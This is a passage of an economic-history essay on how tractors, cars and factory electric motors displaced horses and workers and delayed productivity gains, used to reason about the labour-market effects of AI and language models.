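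Between 1910 and 1960 the average farm always had roughly two workers, counting the family, so fewer workers meant fewer farms. Without the tractor, the 1.72 million workers would have meant at least 956,000 more farms, at the 1960 ratio of 1.8 workers per farm. Sharing the same land among them would have cut the average farm from 297 acres to 239. By this estimate, the tractor explains 37 percent of the growth in farm size since 1910. Olmstead and Rhode call the calculation crude, and it depends on farms having the same number of workers without tractors.

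### The gain to the whole economy

In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) estimate that the United States would have lost $29.2 billion in 1954, or 8.0 percent of that year's gross national product, if its farmers had still depended on the horses and mules of 1910.

Steckel and White first estimated how much land work animals would have needed for feed. In 1910 farms used 6.82 work animals for every 100 acres of crops. At 1954 yields, those animals would have eaten the crop from about 22 of the 100 acres, and crops would have failed on another four. Growing the 1954 output plus the feed would have taken about 429 million acres instead of 329 million, but the country had just under 400 million acres suitable for crops. Steckel and White therefore assumed that the country would export no crops except cotton, add nothing to its stocks of unsold crops, and eat slightly less because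 people would be poorer. These assumptions reduced the total to 382 million acres.

At the 1909 ratio of workers to land, these acres would have needed 14.4 million full-time workers, while actual farms in 1954 used the equivalent of 5.98 million. The other 8.4 million would have had to come from factories and other goods-producing industries, where the average wage was $1.65 an hour. Steckel and White valued the output lost there at that wage, which gives a loss of $27.8 billion. Lost exports, crop stocks and grazing land added about $1.8 billion, and savings on tractor fuel subtracted $0.4 billion.

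Steckel and White consider their estimate cautious because it leaves out the physical strain that tractors spared farmers and the better yields that came from planting and harvesting on time. Crediting mechanisation with a third of the rise in corn yields would raise the figure to 8.5 percent. Robert Fogel used a similar method for the railways in 1890 and estimated about 1 percent. Steckel and White say the difference arose because boats were a fairly good substitute for trains, whereas horses were a poor one for tractors.

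Their 8 percent is better read as the gain from mechanising farms in general, because they count combines and mechanical pickers as products of the tractor and hold labour per acre at its 1909 level. They justify the second choice by arguing that generations of scarce labour had already made horse farming about as sparing with workers as it could be. But horse farming had been improving for decades. A 1938 paper by the economist C. Horace Hamilton, included in the U.S. House of Representatives hearings *Interstate Migration* (1941), reports that growing 100 bushels of wheat took 129 hours of work in 1880 and 86 in 1900, before petrol tractors were on sale. Better horse-drawn machines would probably have released some of the 8.4 million workers anyway. Valuing Olmstead and Rhode's 3.44 billion hours at the same $1.65 instead gives a gain of $5.7 billion, or about 1.6 percent of 1954 output.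 The tractor's own contribution probably lies between 1.6 and 8 percent.

### Tenants in the cotton South

The country as a whole gained, but many of the people who lost their places on farms waited years to share in the gains. Tenants in the cotton South were the least secure. A sharecropper worked 20 or 30 acres with the landlord's tools and mules and gave up half the crop. Share tenants owned their equipment and gave up a quarter to a third. *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (Fligstein, 1983) reports that the South lost about 416,000 white tenants and 313,000 black tenants between 1930 and 1950, roughly half of each group. The change hit black families harder because four in five black farmers were tenants, compared with about half of white farmers. Over the same period the South gained about 160,000 white farm owners and only 8,000 black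 ones.

Fligstein blames federal farm policy more than the tractor. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid cotton growers to plant less. Sharecroppers were entitled to part of the money, but the government sent it to the landlord, and a tenant who felt cheated had to complain to a local committee made up mostly of planters. There were widespread reports that landlords kept the payments and removed tenants or rehired them for day wages. In 1935 some officials in the agency running the programme tried to forbid such removals, and the agency's head, Chester Davis, had those officials forced out.

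To test this account, Fligstein compared 741 cotton-growing counties in nine states between 1930 and 1940. Counties that received more federal money cut more cotton acreage, and counties that cut more acreage lost more tenants. The growth in tractors had no measurable effect on the loss of white tenants and a small effect on the loss of black tenants. For black tenants, the link with acreage cuts was nearly three times as strong as the link with tractors. Tractors also had little effect on migration. Federal payments led to somewhat more tractor purchases, so some of the tractor's effect was a result of the policy.

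The tractor plausibly played a minor role in the Deep South, where tractors were still rare in 1940. But Fligstein's measure, the percentage growth in each county's number of tractors, is rough. By this measure, a county that went from 5 tractors to 15 grew twice as much as one that went from 500 to 1,000. The method could easily miss displacement in western cotton areas, where tractors were already common.

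Texas is the clearest example. It had about 37,000 tractors in 1930 and 99,000 in 1938. Hamilton reported that a single tractor often displaced three to five families, but assumed only one per tractor in estimating that Texas had lost more than 60,000 farm families since 1930. That estimate is simply the number of tractors added, so it is not independent evidence of how many families they displaced. A population survey gives firmer evidence of decline, since it found that the state lost more than 20,000 farms in 1937 alone.

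Some of these families moved to poorer farms where tractors were little use. More went to towns and alternated between odd jobs and field work. A typical tenant in the better cotton districts could expect to clear $800 to $1,000 a year, but only $250 to $300 after becoming a labourer. In 1938 the federal work-relief programme had 80,000 Texas farm families registered, of whom 48,000 were still waiting for a job. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people travelled around picking cotton, often in open trucks owned by contractors who took 5 to 10 cents for every 100 pounds they picked.

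James Abner Turpen, a Texas farmer who had lost his place by late 1937, knew of a landowner who had kept one of six renters, according to his account in Exit78's *tractored out*. Of the other five, one went to Oklahoma, one found another farm and three ended up on work relief. Georgetown University's *Shrinking Ownership* includes a photograph that Dorothea Lange took the following year in neighbouring Childress County, to which the economist Paul Taylor added the words "Tractors replace not only mules, but people".

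Even there, the tractor was one of several causes. Drought and dust storms struck the southern plains from 1934, and a federal official told the House committee that a few counties had lost as much as 40 percent of their farm population. *Agricultural Adjustment Administration and the Decline of Oklahoma Cotton Tenancy* attributes the early removals in Oklahoma more directly to the rules of the federal cotton programme than to the drought. Across the South in the 1930s, federal payments and acreage cuts probably pushed out more tenants than tractors did, though tractors were an important cause in Texas.

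### Pushed by machines or pulled by wages

The Second World War turned the surplus of cotton workers into a shortage. Afterwards, factories, building firms and shops kept offering steadier jobs at higher pay, and black Southerners also left to escape segregation. Many farmers took outside jobs without moving. By 1954 almost half of the country's farm operators had paid work off the farm, and more than a million of them worked at it over 200 days a year.

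Wages help to show whether machines pushed workers off farms or better jobs elsewhere pulled them away. Farm pay should fall if farmers need fewer workers, and rise if they must compete for those who remain. The steep rise in farm pay in the 1940s therefore suggests that pull was stronger in those years. But a wage gap alone does not make people move. Fligstein points out that the North had paid better since the Civil War, yet few Southerners left before 1915.

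Economists have studied the question most closely for cotton picking. International Harvester began producing mechanical cotton pickers commercially in 1948, after engineers had mounted one on a Farmall tractor. In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1986) attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting.

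Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using better data from 12 states for 1949 to 1964. They argue that Peterson and Kislev compared only two causes and so missed the effects of falling cotton prices and of government programmes that limited planting. In 1958 one such programme took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, 29 percent of the area planted in 1956. Grove and Heinicke found that city wages attracted pickers, but that falling demand for their work mattered more. The pay for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31 percent after inflation, whereas a shortage of pickers should have raised it. Hourly earnings probably fell by less, because cotton yields rose by 81 percent and pickers could work faster in a heavier crop.

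Treating the decades separately resolves much of the disagreement. In 1946 machines picked virtually no cotton, so the workers who left during the war cannot have lost their jobs to mechanical pickers. Grove and Heinicke cite the economic historian Gavin Wright, who saw workers as drawn away in the 1940s and pushed out in the 1950s. Workers who lost jobs in the cotton fields did not always leave the South. In separate work, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker, and some displaced workers may have stayed nearby in poverty. The federal government had subsidised the mechanisation of cotton, but proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move came to nothing.

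The tractor also created some jobs. By 1939 tractor makers employed more wage-earners than the rest of the farm-equipment industry. But most people who left farming needed work in industries that had little to do with tractors, and the supply of those jobs changed far more between 1937 and 1945 than the tractor did. The state of the wider job market therefore matters at least as much to the comparison with language models as the number of tasks a machine takes over.

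### Land, crop prices and bought fuel

A horse on an early twentieth-century farm ate the crop from about three acres a year. At the peak in 1915, feeding working animals took about 93 million acres of American cropland, 79 million for animals on farms and 14 million for those in cities, mines and elsewhere. By 1960 the total was only 5 million. Farm horses and mules had also grazed roughly 80 million acres of pasture, most of which was later used for dairy cows and beef cattle. Cropland stopped expanding after about 1920, but replacing horses had much the same effect as opening new land.

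Olmstead and Rhode think the extra output almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices and added to the pressure for federal farm support. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so extra output mainly pushes the price down. A farmer could cut costs by buying a tractor, but when many did, part of the saving passed to consumers. Hamilton made much the same argument in 1938, adding that farmers still had to pay for land, machinery and fuel after prices had fallen.

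It is uncertain how much the fall in land needed for feed contributed to the interwar slump in farm prices. That land shrank by 28 million acres between 1915 and 1930, but about 12 million of those acres had fed animals off the farm, which were replaced mainly by motor vehicles rather than tractors. The tractor is an even less likely cause of the price crash after the First World War, since very few farms had one by then.

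Farmers who had grown feed for their draft animals now had to buy fuel. In 1955 they spent about $2.2 billion on tractors, of which $1.1 billion went on fuel and oil, $0.4 billion on repairs and $0.7 billion on new machines after trade-ins. That was only about 6 percent of their farm and living costs, and tractors made them less dependent on hired workers, who were hard to find at busy times. Dependence on a few manufacturers was a more serious complaint. Hamilton quoted a Federal Trade Commission report that International Harvester had made record profits in 1937, when farmers' cash income was nearly 18 percent below its 1929 level. The commission thought that the company could not have raised its prices as it did in a competitive market.

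Tractors took much of the heavy lifting out of farm work, though they could also overturn and crush their drivers.

### The opposition

The Horse Association of America led the organised opposition to the tractor. Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, argued in the newspaper report *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss* that cars, trucks and tractors had displaced millions of horses and turned their feed land over to human food, which ruined the market for farmers' crops. The association also claimed that buying fuel and machines had bankrupted many farmers in the early 1920s. Dinsmore was probably right that the freed land lowered prices, but too few farms had tractors to have caused many of those bankruptcies. A farmer who went back to horses would have paid the full cost of switching but barely affected the price of grain.

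Dinsmore also argued that horses were the better buy. In a Chicago debate, reported in the newspaper article *Debate Merits of Horse and Tractor*, he recommended larger horse teams and took recent cuts in tractor prices as a sign that the makers were desperate. George Fuller, arguing for tractors, replied that they saved time in planting and harvesting. The case for horses had some academic support in the 1920s. *Power on the Farm*, in New Zealand's Wairarapa Daily Times, reported that J. L. Edmonds of the University of Illinois had written that practically all the cost studies to date favoured horses.

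The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a large farmers' organisation, also urged farmers to use more horses and feed them their surplus grain. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, called this a retreat from the machinery era. The association revived briefly during the Depression. Time magazine, which called Dinsmore the association's "secretary and propagandist", reported that on a tour of Illinois and Iowa he had found 18 horses at field work for every tractor. The Online Books Page's *More about Horse and Mule Association of America* shows that by 1942 the association had become the Horse and Mule Association of America and was publishing advice on how four animals could do the work of six.

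Texans who wanted to protect small farmers proposed taxing large landholdings instead of tractors. Turpen wanted a land tax that rose with the size of the farm, which "would put the little man back again". In a survey on farm tenancy in the House committee's record, most respondents supported a tax that would largely spare small owner-operated farms and charge investors an increasing rate. They narrowly rejected a legal limit on farm size.

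## Horses and motor vehicles

The Horse Association of America blamed cars and trucks as well as tractors for the horse's decline, and in the cities it was right. Horses almost disappeared from cities between 1910 and 1925, while the same decline took about four decades on farms. Even on farms, cars initially spread faster than tractors, and by 1930 about three times as many Midwestern farms had a car as had a tractor.

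### How cars and trucks spread

Americans had 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and 194,400 in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). Workers built these early cars largely by hand, and most buyers were rich. In 1908 Ford introduced the Model T at about $950 and made 10,000 of them. By 1924 it was making 2 million a year at about $300 each, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*. Consumer prices nearly doubled in those years, so the real price fell by more than four-fifths. Much of the saving came from the assembly line, which divides the work into small jobs and carries the car from one worker to the next.

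By 1920 there were about 8 million cars on the road, and by 1930 about 23 million. Trucks started later. Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* lists 10,100 trucks for 1910 and 42,400 for 1912. By 1930 there were about 3.7 million.

There was roughly one car for every ten households in 1915. About a quarter of households had a car in 1920 and about 60 percent in 1930, so car ownership took some 15 years to rise from 10 to 60 percent. Tractor ownership among farms took about 27 years to make the same rise, from 1927 to 1954.

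But the share of households with a car hardly rose through the Depression and the war, and it was still about 60 percent around 1950. It passed 80 percent in the 1960s and eventually levelled off a little above 90. If we take that as the ceiling, the car's 10–90 lag ran from about 1915 to about 1970, or about 55 years, which is longer than any of the estimates for the tractor. Anyone extrapolating in 1929 from the car's growth so far would have expected a much shorter lag.

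Cars probably spread faster than tractors at first largely because they had less to do. A farmer could drive to town in a Model T and keep the horses for field work, but a corn farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 still needed most of the team. The same car suited a doctor in Boston and a farmer in Iowa, so Ford could sell one design to nearly everyone.

Cars needed things that horses had not, above all hard, smooth roads. The federal government began matching state spending on roads in 1916, suspended the programme during the First World War and resumed it in earnest in the 1920s. North Jersey History Center's *The Triumph of the Automobile* says that as more households bought cars, manufacturers gained political influence, which increased the pressure for better roads. Those roads in turn made cars more useful. Drivers paid for part of the work through petrol taxes, which Oregon introduced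 in 1919 and every state had by 1929.

Fuel was easier to provide because refineries already produced petrol as a by-product of making lamp kerosene. Early motorists bought it in cans from general stores, and by 1929 the country had more than 120,000 filling stations. Blacksmiths and bicycle shops took up car repairs. When tractors began to sell in large numbers, many country towns therefore already had petrol and someone who could mend an engine.

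### Horses left the cities before the farms

Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. Tim H (2025), in *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester each day at the start of 1830, the year a railway opened between the cities, and that only one did by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the railways brought far more of both. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

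Horse numbers also rose in the United States. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the country had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840. The human population grew about four and a half times over the same period, so there were more horses and mules per person at the end of the railway age than at its beginning.

The internal combustion engine ended this growth, first in the cities. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89 percent in 15 years. City owners had to buy all their feed and stable their horses on expensive land. City horses also did mainly one job, pulling vehicles along streets, and trucks could do all of it.

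The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and dropped below 3 million by 1960. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the animals' pulling power with the head counts that Csorba compiled for the US Department of Agriculture in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959).

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Animal horsepower on farms (millions) |
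|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 | 21.0 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 1960 | under 3 | 3.0 |

These figures contradict a claim popular in discussions of AI. An essay quoted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025) says that engines improved steadily for two centuries and had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, and that 90 percent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The number on farms fell by about 59 percent in those twenty years, and animal horsepower by about 53 percent. The steepest twenty-year drop in the table, from 1940 to 1960, was about 80 percent. The essay's 90 percent figure is roughly right for city horses between 1910 and 1925.

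The essay concludes that engines improved gradually but became the horse's equal suddenly. Breeding partly fits this pattern, since it collapsed within a few years in the early 1920s, but the animals already born went on working.

Head counts also overstate how much work the last horses did. In 1956 about a third of farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. Horse-drawn planters covered an average of 16 acres each, down from 36 in 1941. About 6 percent of the animals that left farms in 1940 went to slaughter, but by 1956 nearly half did, mostly to make dog and cat food.

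### Leontief's comparison of workers with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in 1973, expected human labour to lose its place in production as the horse had when tractors arrived. He made the case in a chapter he wrote for the National Academy of Engineering in 1983, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that the machines of the industrial revolution took over physical effort but needed people to guide them, which made people's mental abilities more valuable and raised their wages. Computers, he argued, take over the guiding as well, so in principle a machine can replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

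Leontief rejected the claim that people who lose their jobs in one industry will always find work in another, comparing it to promising new jobs to horses replaced by machines. He thought accepting lower pay would only delay the loss of jobs, just as feeding horses fewer oats might have delayed the purchase of tractors. Tractors could keep improving, while there was a limit to how much a horse's feed could be cut.

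His forecast has not come true so far. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The race between machines and humans* cites him predicting as early as 1952 that new industries would not employ everyone who wanted a job. American unemployment topped 10 percent in 1982, the year before the chapter appeared, and has mostly been far lower since. Tim H points out that median real wages have not fallen either, although they have risen little above their 1979 level.

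But a good record does not prove the warning wrong, because horses also had a good record until about 1910, as the economist Brad DeLong points out in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*. Economists usually reason that a new machine lowers prices, so customers have money to spend on other things, which creates work for anyone the machine displaced. DeLong replies that the same reasoning would have guaranteed work for horses. In his view, people kept their value because every machine so far, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it, and that is no longer certain.

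### Why the horse stopped paying for its keep

Some economists think the law of comparative advantage rules out mass unemployment. A worker has a comparative advantage over a machine in a task if the worker gives up less other output to do it, even if the machine is better at every task. Tim H uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not keep horses from being replaced by motor vehicles.

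Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If there are three acres to plough, the farmer should give one to the horse so the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, using the horse adds $1.00 a day. If the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but the work may still earn less than the horse costs to keep.

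A better tractor can make a horse's work worth less. If the tractor's hauling capacity doubles, each acre the horse works frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. But if the price of haulage falls to 4 cents per ton-mile, those 20 ton-miles bring in only 80 cents. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) thinks this is roughly what happened, with engines making food and transport so abundant that the horse's unchanging output no longer covered its upkeep.

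Readers of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* pointed out that this account did not explain why the value of a horse's work fell faster than the cost of keeping it. Engines had also made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Tim H conceded that the original post had not explained this, and suggested that the reason was the costs tractors did not reduce, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Another commenter added the cost of land. A third thought that horses had become less productive off the farm because towns had rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse.

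The farmer's time looks like the best of these explanations. Tim H's only figure for the share of feed in a horse's upkeep came from a chatbot, but Olmstead and Rhode report better evidence, the Department of Agriculture's estimates of working hours. In 1944 American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after 12.6 million horses and mules, or about 63 hours per animal, and every team also needed a driver. Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, so the cost of those hours doubled while horses did the same work as before. Farmers gave up horses partly because of this rise in the cost of labor.

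People need costly help to do their work too, such as offices, tools and vehicles. Tim H sketched a model of this in the comments:

Y = H·L^α·K^(1−α) + R·M

Y is the economy's total output. In the first term, L workers use K machines, and H measures how productive they are together. In the second, M machines work alone with productivity R. α, usually about two-thirds, is labour's share of the income from the first kind of production.

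Owners will move machines from one use to the other until an extra machine earns the same in both. An extra machine working alone produces R, and an extra machine given to the workers produces (1−α)·H·(L/K)^α. Setting the two equal shows that machines per worker, K/L, are proportional to (H/R)^(1/α), so as machines that work alone improve, owners give workers less equipment. The wage is what one more worker adds, α·H·(K/L)^(1−α), which makes it proportional to

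(H / R^(1−α))^(1/α)

For the wage to stay constant, H must grow 1−α times as fast as R, or a third as fast. If R grows by 10 percent a year, H has to grow by about 3.3 percent a year. If H grows by only 1.5 percent a year, the wage falls by about 2.75 percent a year and halves in 25 years.

In the model, wages can fall even while workers become more productive. But the model assumes that machines working alone can make everything people make, and the main dispute is whether they ever will be able to.

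### When the same could happen to people

So far, people have moved to new work, but horses could not. The Teamsters, an American union formed by wagon drivers in 1903, is still named after people who drove teams of animals, but its members learned to drive the trucks that replaced the horses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main answer to Leontief is that as machines take over old tasks, people find new and more complex ones in which they have the advantage, whereas horses had no such advantage. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents this argument as a formal model. In the model, automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. But if renting machines becomes cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything and the argument no longer holds.

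Tabarrok expects people to keep their advantage because AI and people are good at different things. He argues that an engine was about a hundred times better than a horse at every job, so there was nothing left for the horse to specialise in. That was roughly true by 1960, but in 1920 the usual tractor could not cultivate a growing crop, although it could plough. In a 1915 sales booklet, International Harvester assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. AI's poor performance on some tasks today is therefore weak evidence that it will always do them badly.

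Brynjolfsson and McAfee offer a different reason for optimism, which is that people want other people to serve them, coach them and perform for them. Horses have kept some work of this kind. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals, about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, and nearly all were used for recreation. If the only jobs left for people were those that by definition require a human, they could still support many people, though perhaps far from all.

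Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee list these among the differences that Leontief missed, but Leontief had written that the outcome would have been "very different" if horses had been able to join a political party. He wanted shorter working hours and public payments to make up lost income. Owning capital would protect only those who have it, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. They point to Alaska, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year from a fund built on oil revenue. Measures like these can keep people from going hungry when their labour loses its value, but they do not create demand for that labour.

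Machines would displace workers as they did horses only if they could do every task that people could move to, for less than a person costs to keep. Wages would not have to reach zero, only fall below the cost of food and housing. Cheaper goods would reduce the cost of living, as cheaper hay did for horses, but land and housing might not get cheaper at the same rate. Some forecasters expect AI to match experts at nearly every task within a few years. That would meet much of the condition for desk work, but people could still move to physical jobs until robots also became cheap and skilled. In Tabarrok's worst case, robots of about human intelligence replace many workers while adding little to growth.

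### Road deaths, suburbs and pollution

Besides replacing horses, cars caused harm that governments were slow to address. Road deaths in the United States rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to a peak of more than 54,000 in 1972. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 to a little over 4 in the same period, but Americans drove so much more that total deaths still rose. Congress passed the first national law on vehicle safety standards in 1966, 58 years after the Model T went on sale.

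Cars also let people live far from their work. The share of Americans living in suburbs rose from about 7 percent in 1910 to about 38 percent in 1970. Cars caused only part of this growth, since trams had started the move to the suburbs, and federal mortgage insurance and motorways sped it up after the Second World War.

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turned exhaust fumes into the smog over Los Angeles. Congress did not order carmakers to cut the main pollutants by 90 percent until 1970, and most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, from 1975. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly, despite warnings from public health experts, and the federal ban for road vehicles did not take effect until 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between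 the late 1970s and about 1990, as sales of leaded petrol fell and food companies stopped using lead solder in cans.

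## Factory electrification and the wait for productivity gains

Electric motors replaced steam engines in American factories between about 1890 and 1930, while cars and tractors were replacing horses. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Assuming they would eventually have supplied all of it, the 10–90 lag is about 31 years counting from 1899, or 37 counting from 1909. The tractor's lag, measured by horsepower, was about 32 years, so the two machines spread at a similar pace. Economists writing about AI cite factory electrification more often than tractors because manufacturers used electricity for decades before their productivity rose sharply.

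### Shafts and belts

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-driven factory worked. A single engine turned a metal shaft, about 3 inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and from these down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that moved its belt onto a driving pulley. Other belts ran up to the next floor through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fires spread.

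Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft that drove them, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Workers spent much of their time tightening belts and filling oilers. Estimates of the power used just to turn the shafts range from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output.

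Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, and motors of more than one horsepower became reliable in 1885. At first, owners mostly put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

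In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting. This system, known as group drive, let a firm run one department late without turning the shafts in the others, and it typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so cutting it by a quarter lowered total costs by at most 0.75 percent.

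### A motor on every machine

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load plus a margin. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

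Once the shafts were gone, however, firms could arrange machines in the order in which the product needed them, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and lamps and skylights could light the floor properly. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey. A firm could add a department without rehanging any shafts, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. Motors also ran at a steadier speed than belts, which slipped.

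F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the belts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

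Engineers knew this by 1901, but unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, partly because few owners would scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked. Many machines also weren't built to take their own motors, and as late as 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models. Cheap electricity came late too. In 1909 factories still generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57 percent of it from utilities, which had installed large steam turbines and joined small networks into bigger ones.

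### David's dynamo and the surge of the 1920s

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers. Three years earlier the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's equivalent of the computer was the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David, who dated the electric lamp to 1879 and the first central power stations to 1881. Someone living in 1900 was as far from those breakthroughs as David's readers were from Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor. In 1900 only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electricity supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half.

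The productivity gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. Economists usually measure them with total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by only 14 percent in farming, the smallest gain of any sector. Yet tractors went from about a tenth of farm horsepower to two-fifths over the same period.

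*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's paper, attributes only about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. David and Wright add that the hourly wage in industry, after inflation, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans had arrived each year, but the war interrupted that immigration and Congress then restricted it. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories, where one unreliable worker could hold up everyone else.

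Electrification did not guarantee a productivity surge as large as the American one. British manufacturers electrified later but faster, and by the end of the 1930s they relied on electric power about as much as American manufacturers did. Yet their total factor productivity growth rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice in adapting to high wages, and that American high schools produced more of the workers the new factories needed.

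### One case is not a general law

Many writers on AI infer from factory electrification that a general-purpose technology disappoints for a generation and then raises productivity. The main objection is that this generalises from one case, which economists remember because it ended well. A technology that never raises productivity much also goes through years without visible gains, and nobody can tell during those years whether the gains will come. David and Wright gave much the same warning about computers. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge must come, or when.

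Edquist and Henrekson, who compared steam, electricity and computing, think the technology probably improved much faster in computing than in the other two. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* answers sceptics who saw little in common between electricity and computers. American output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which partly supported the comparison, but the boom soon faded.

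The reasons for the delay apply only partly to language models. Factory owners waited for old plants to wear out, whereas a firm can use a language model on the computers it already has. But one of the differences David lists is that a firm's records and procedures do not wear out as machinery does, so no breakdown forces the firm to replace them. Firms could therefore start reorganising their offices sooner than manufacturers started rebuilding their factories, but take longer to finish.

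### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. They count a machine that a firm buys as investment, and so as part of the economy's output, but they mostly miss what the firm's staff produce when they are paid to retrain, rewrite procedures and adapt software. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this makes productivity growth look too low while firms are adapting to a new general-purpose technology and too high later, when the hidden investment starts to raise ordinary output. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

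Take a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. In year 1 it moves ten of them off production to redesign the work around new software. In year 2 all 100 are back in production and make 112 units. Suppose also that the redesign must earn two units a year to justify the ten units of output lost in year 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 112 |
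| Redesign work they miss | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Return on the redesign | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1 and then rises by 24 percent in year 2. True productivity stays level in year 1, because the firm produces as much as before, with new procedures making up a tenth of its output. It rises by 10 percent in year 2, because two of the 112 units are the return on the earlier investment in procedures.

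Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a general formula for the error:

measured growth − true growth = g(1 − η) − η·X + (1 − η)·s·g(U)

Here g is a growth rate, and η is the share of true output that statisticians miss. X is the growth that comes from the labour and capital they count. U is the stock of uncounted capital, such as the redesigned procedures, and s is what that stock earns as a share of counted output. In the example the workforce does not grow, so X is zero. In year 1 the counted share of output, 1 − η, falls from 100 to 90 percent, which accounts for the whole 10 percent error. In year 2 its return to 100 percent overstates growth by about 11 percent, and the redesign's earnings add a little under 2 percent.

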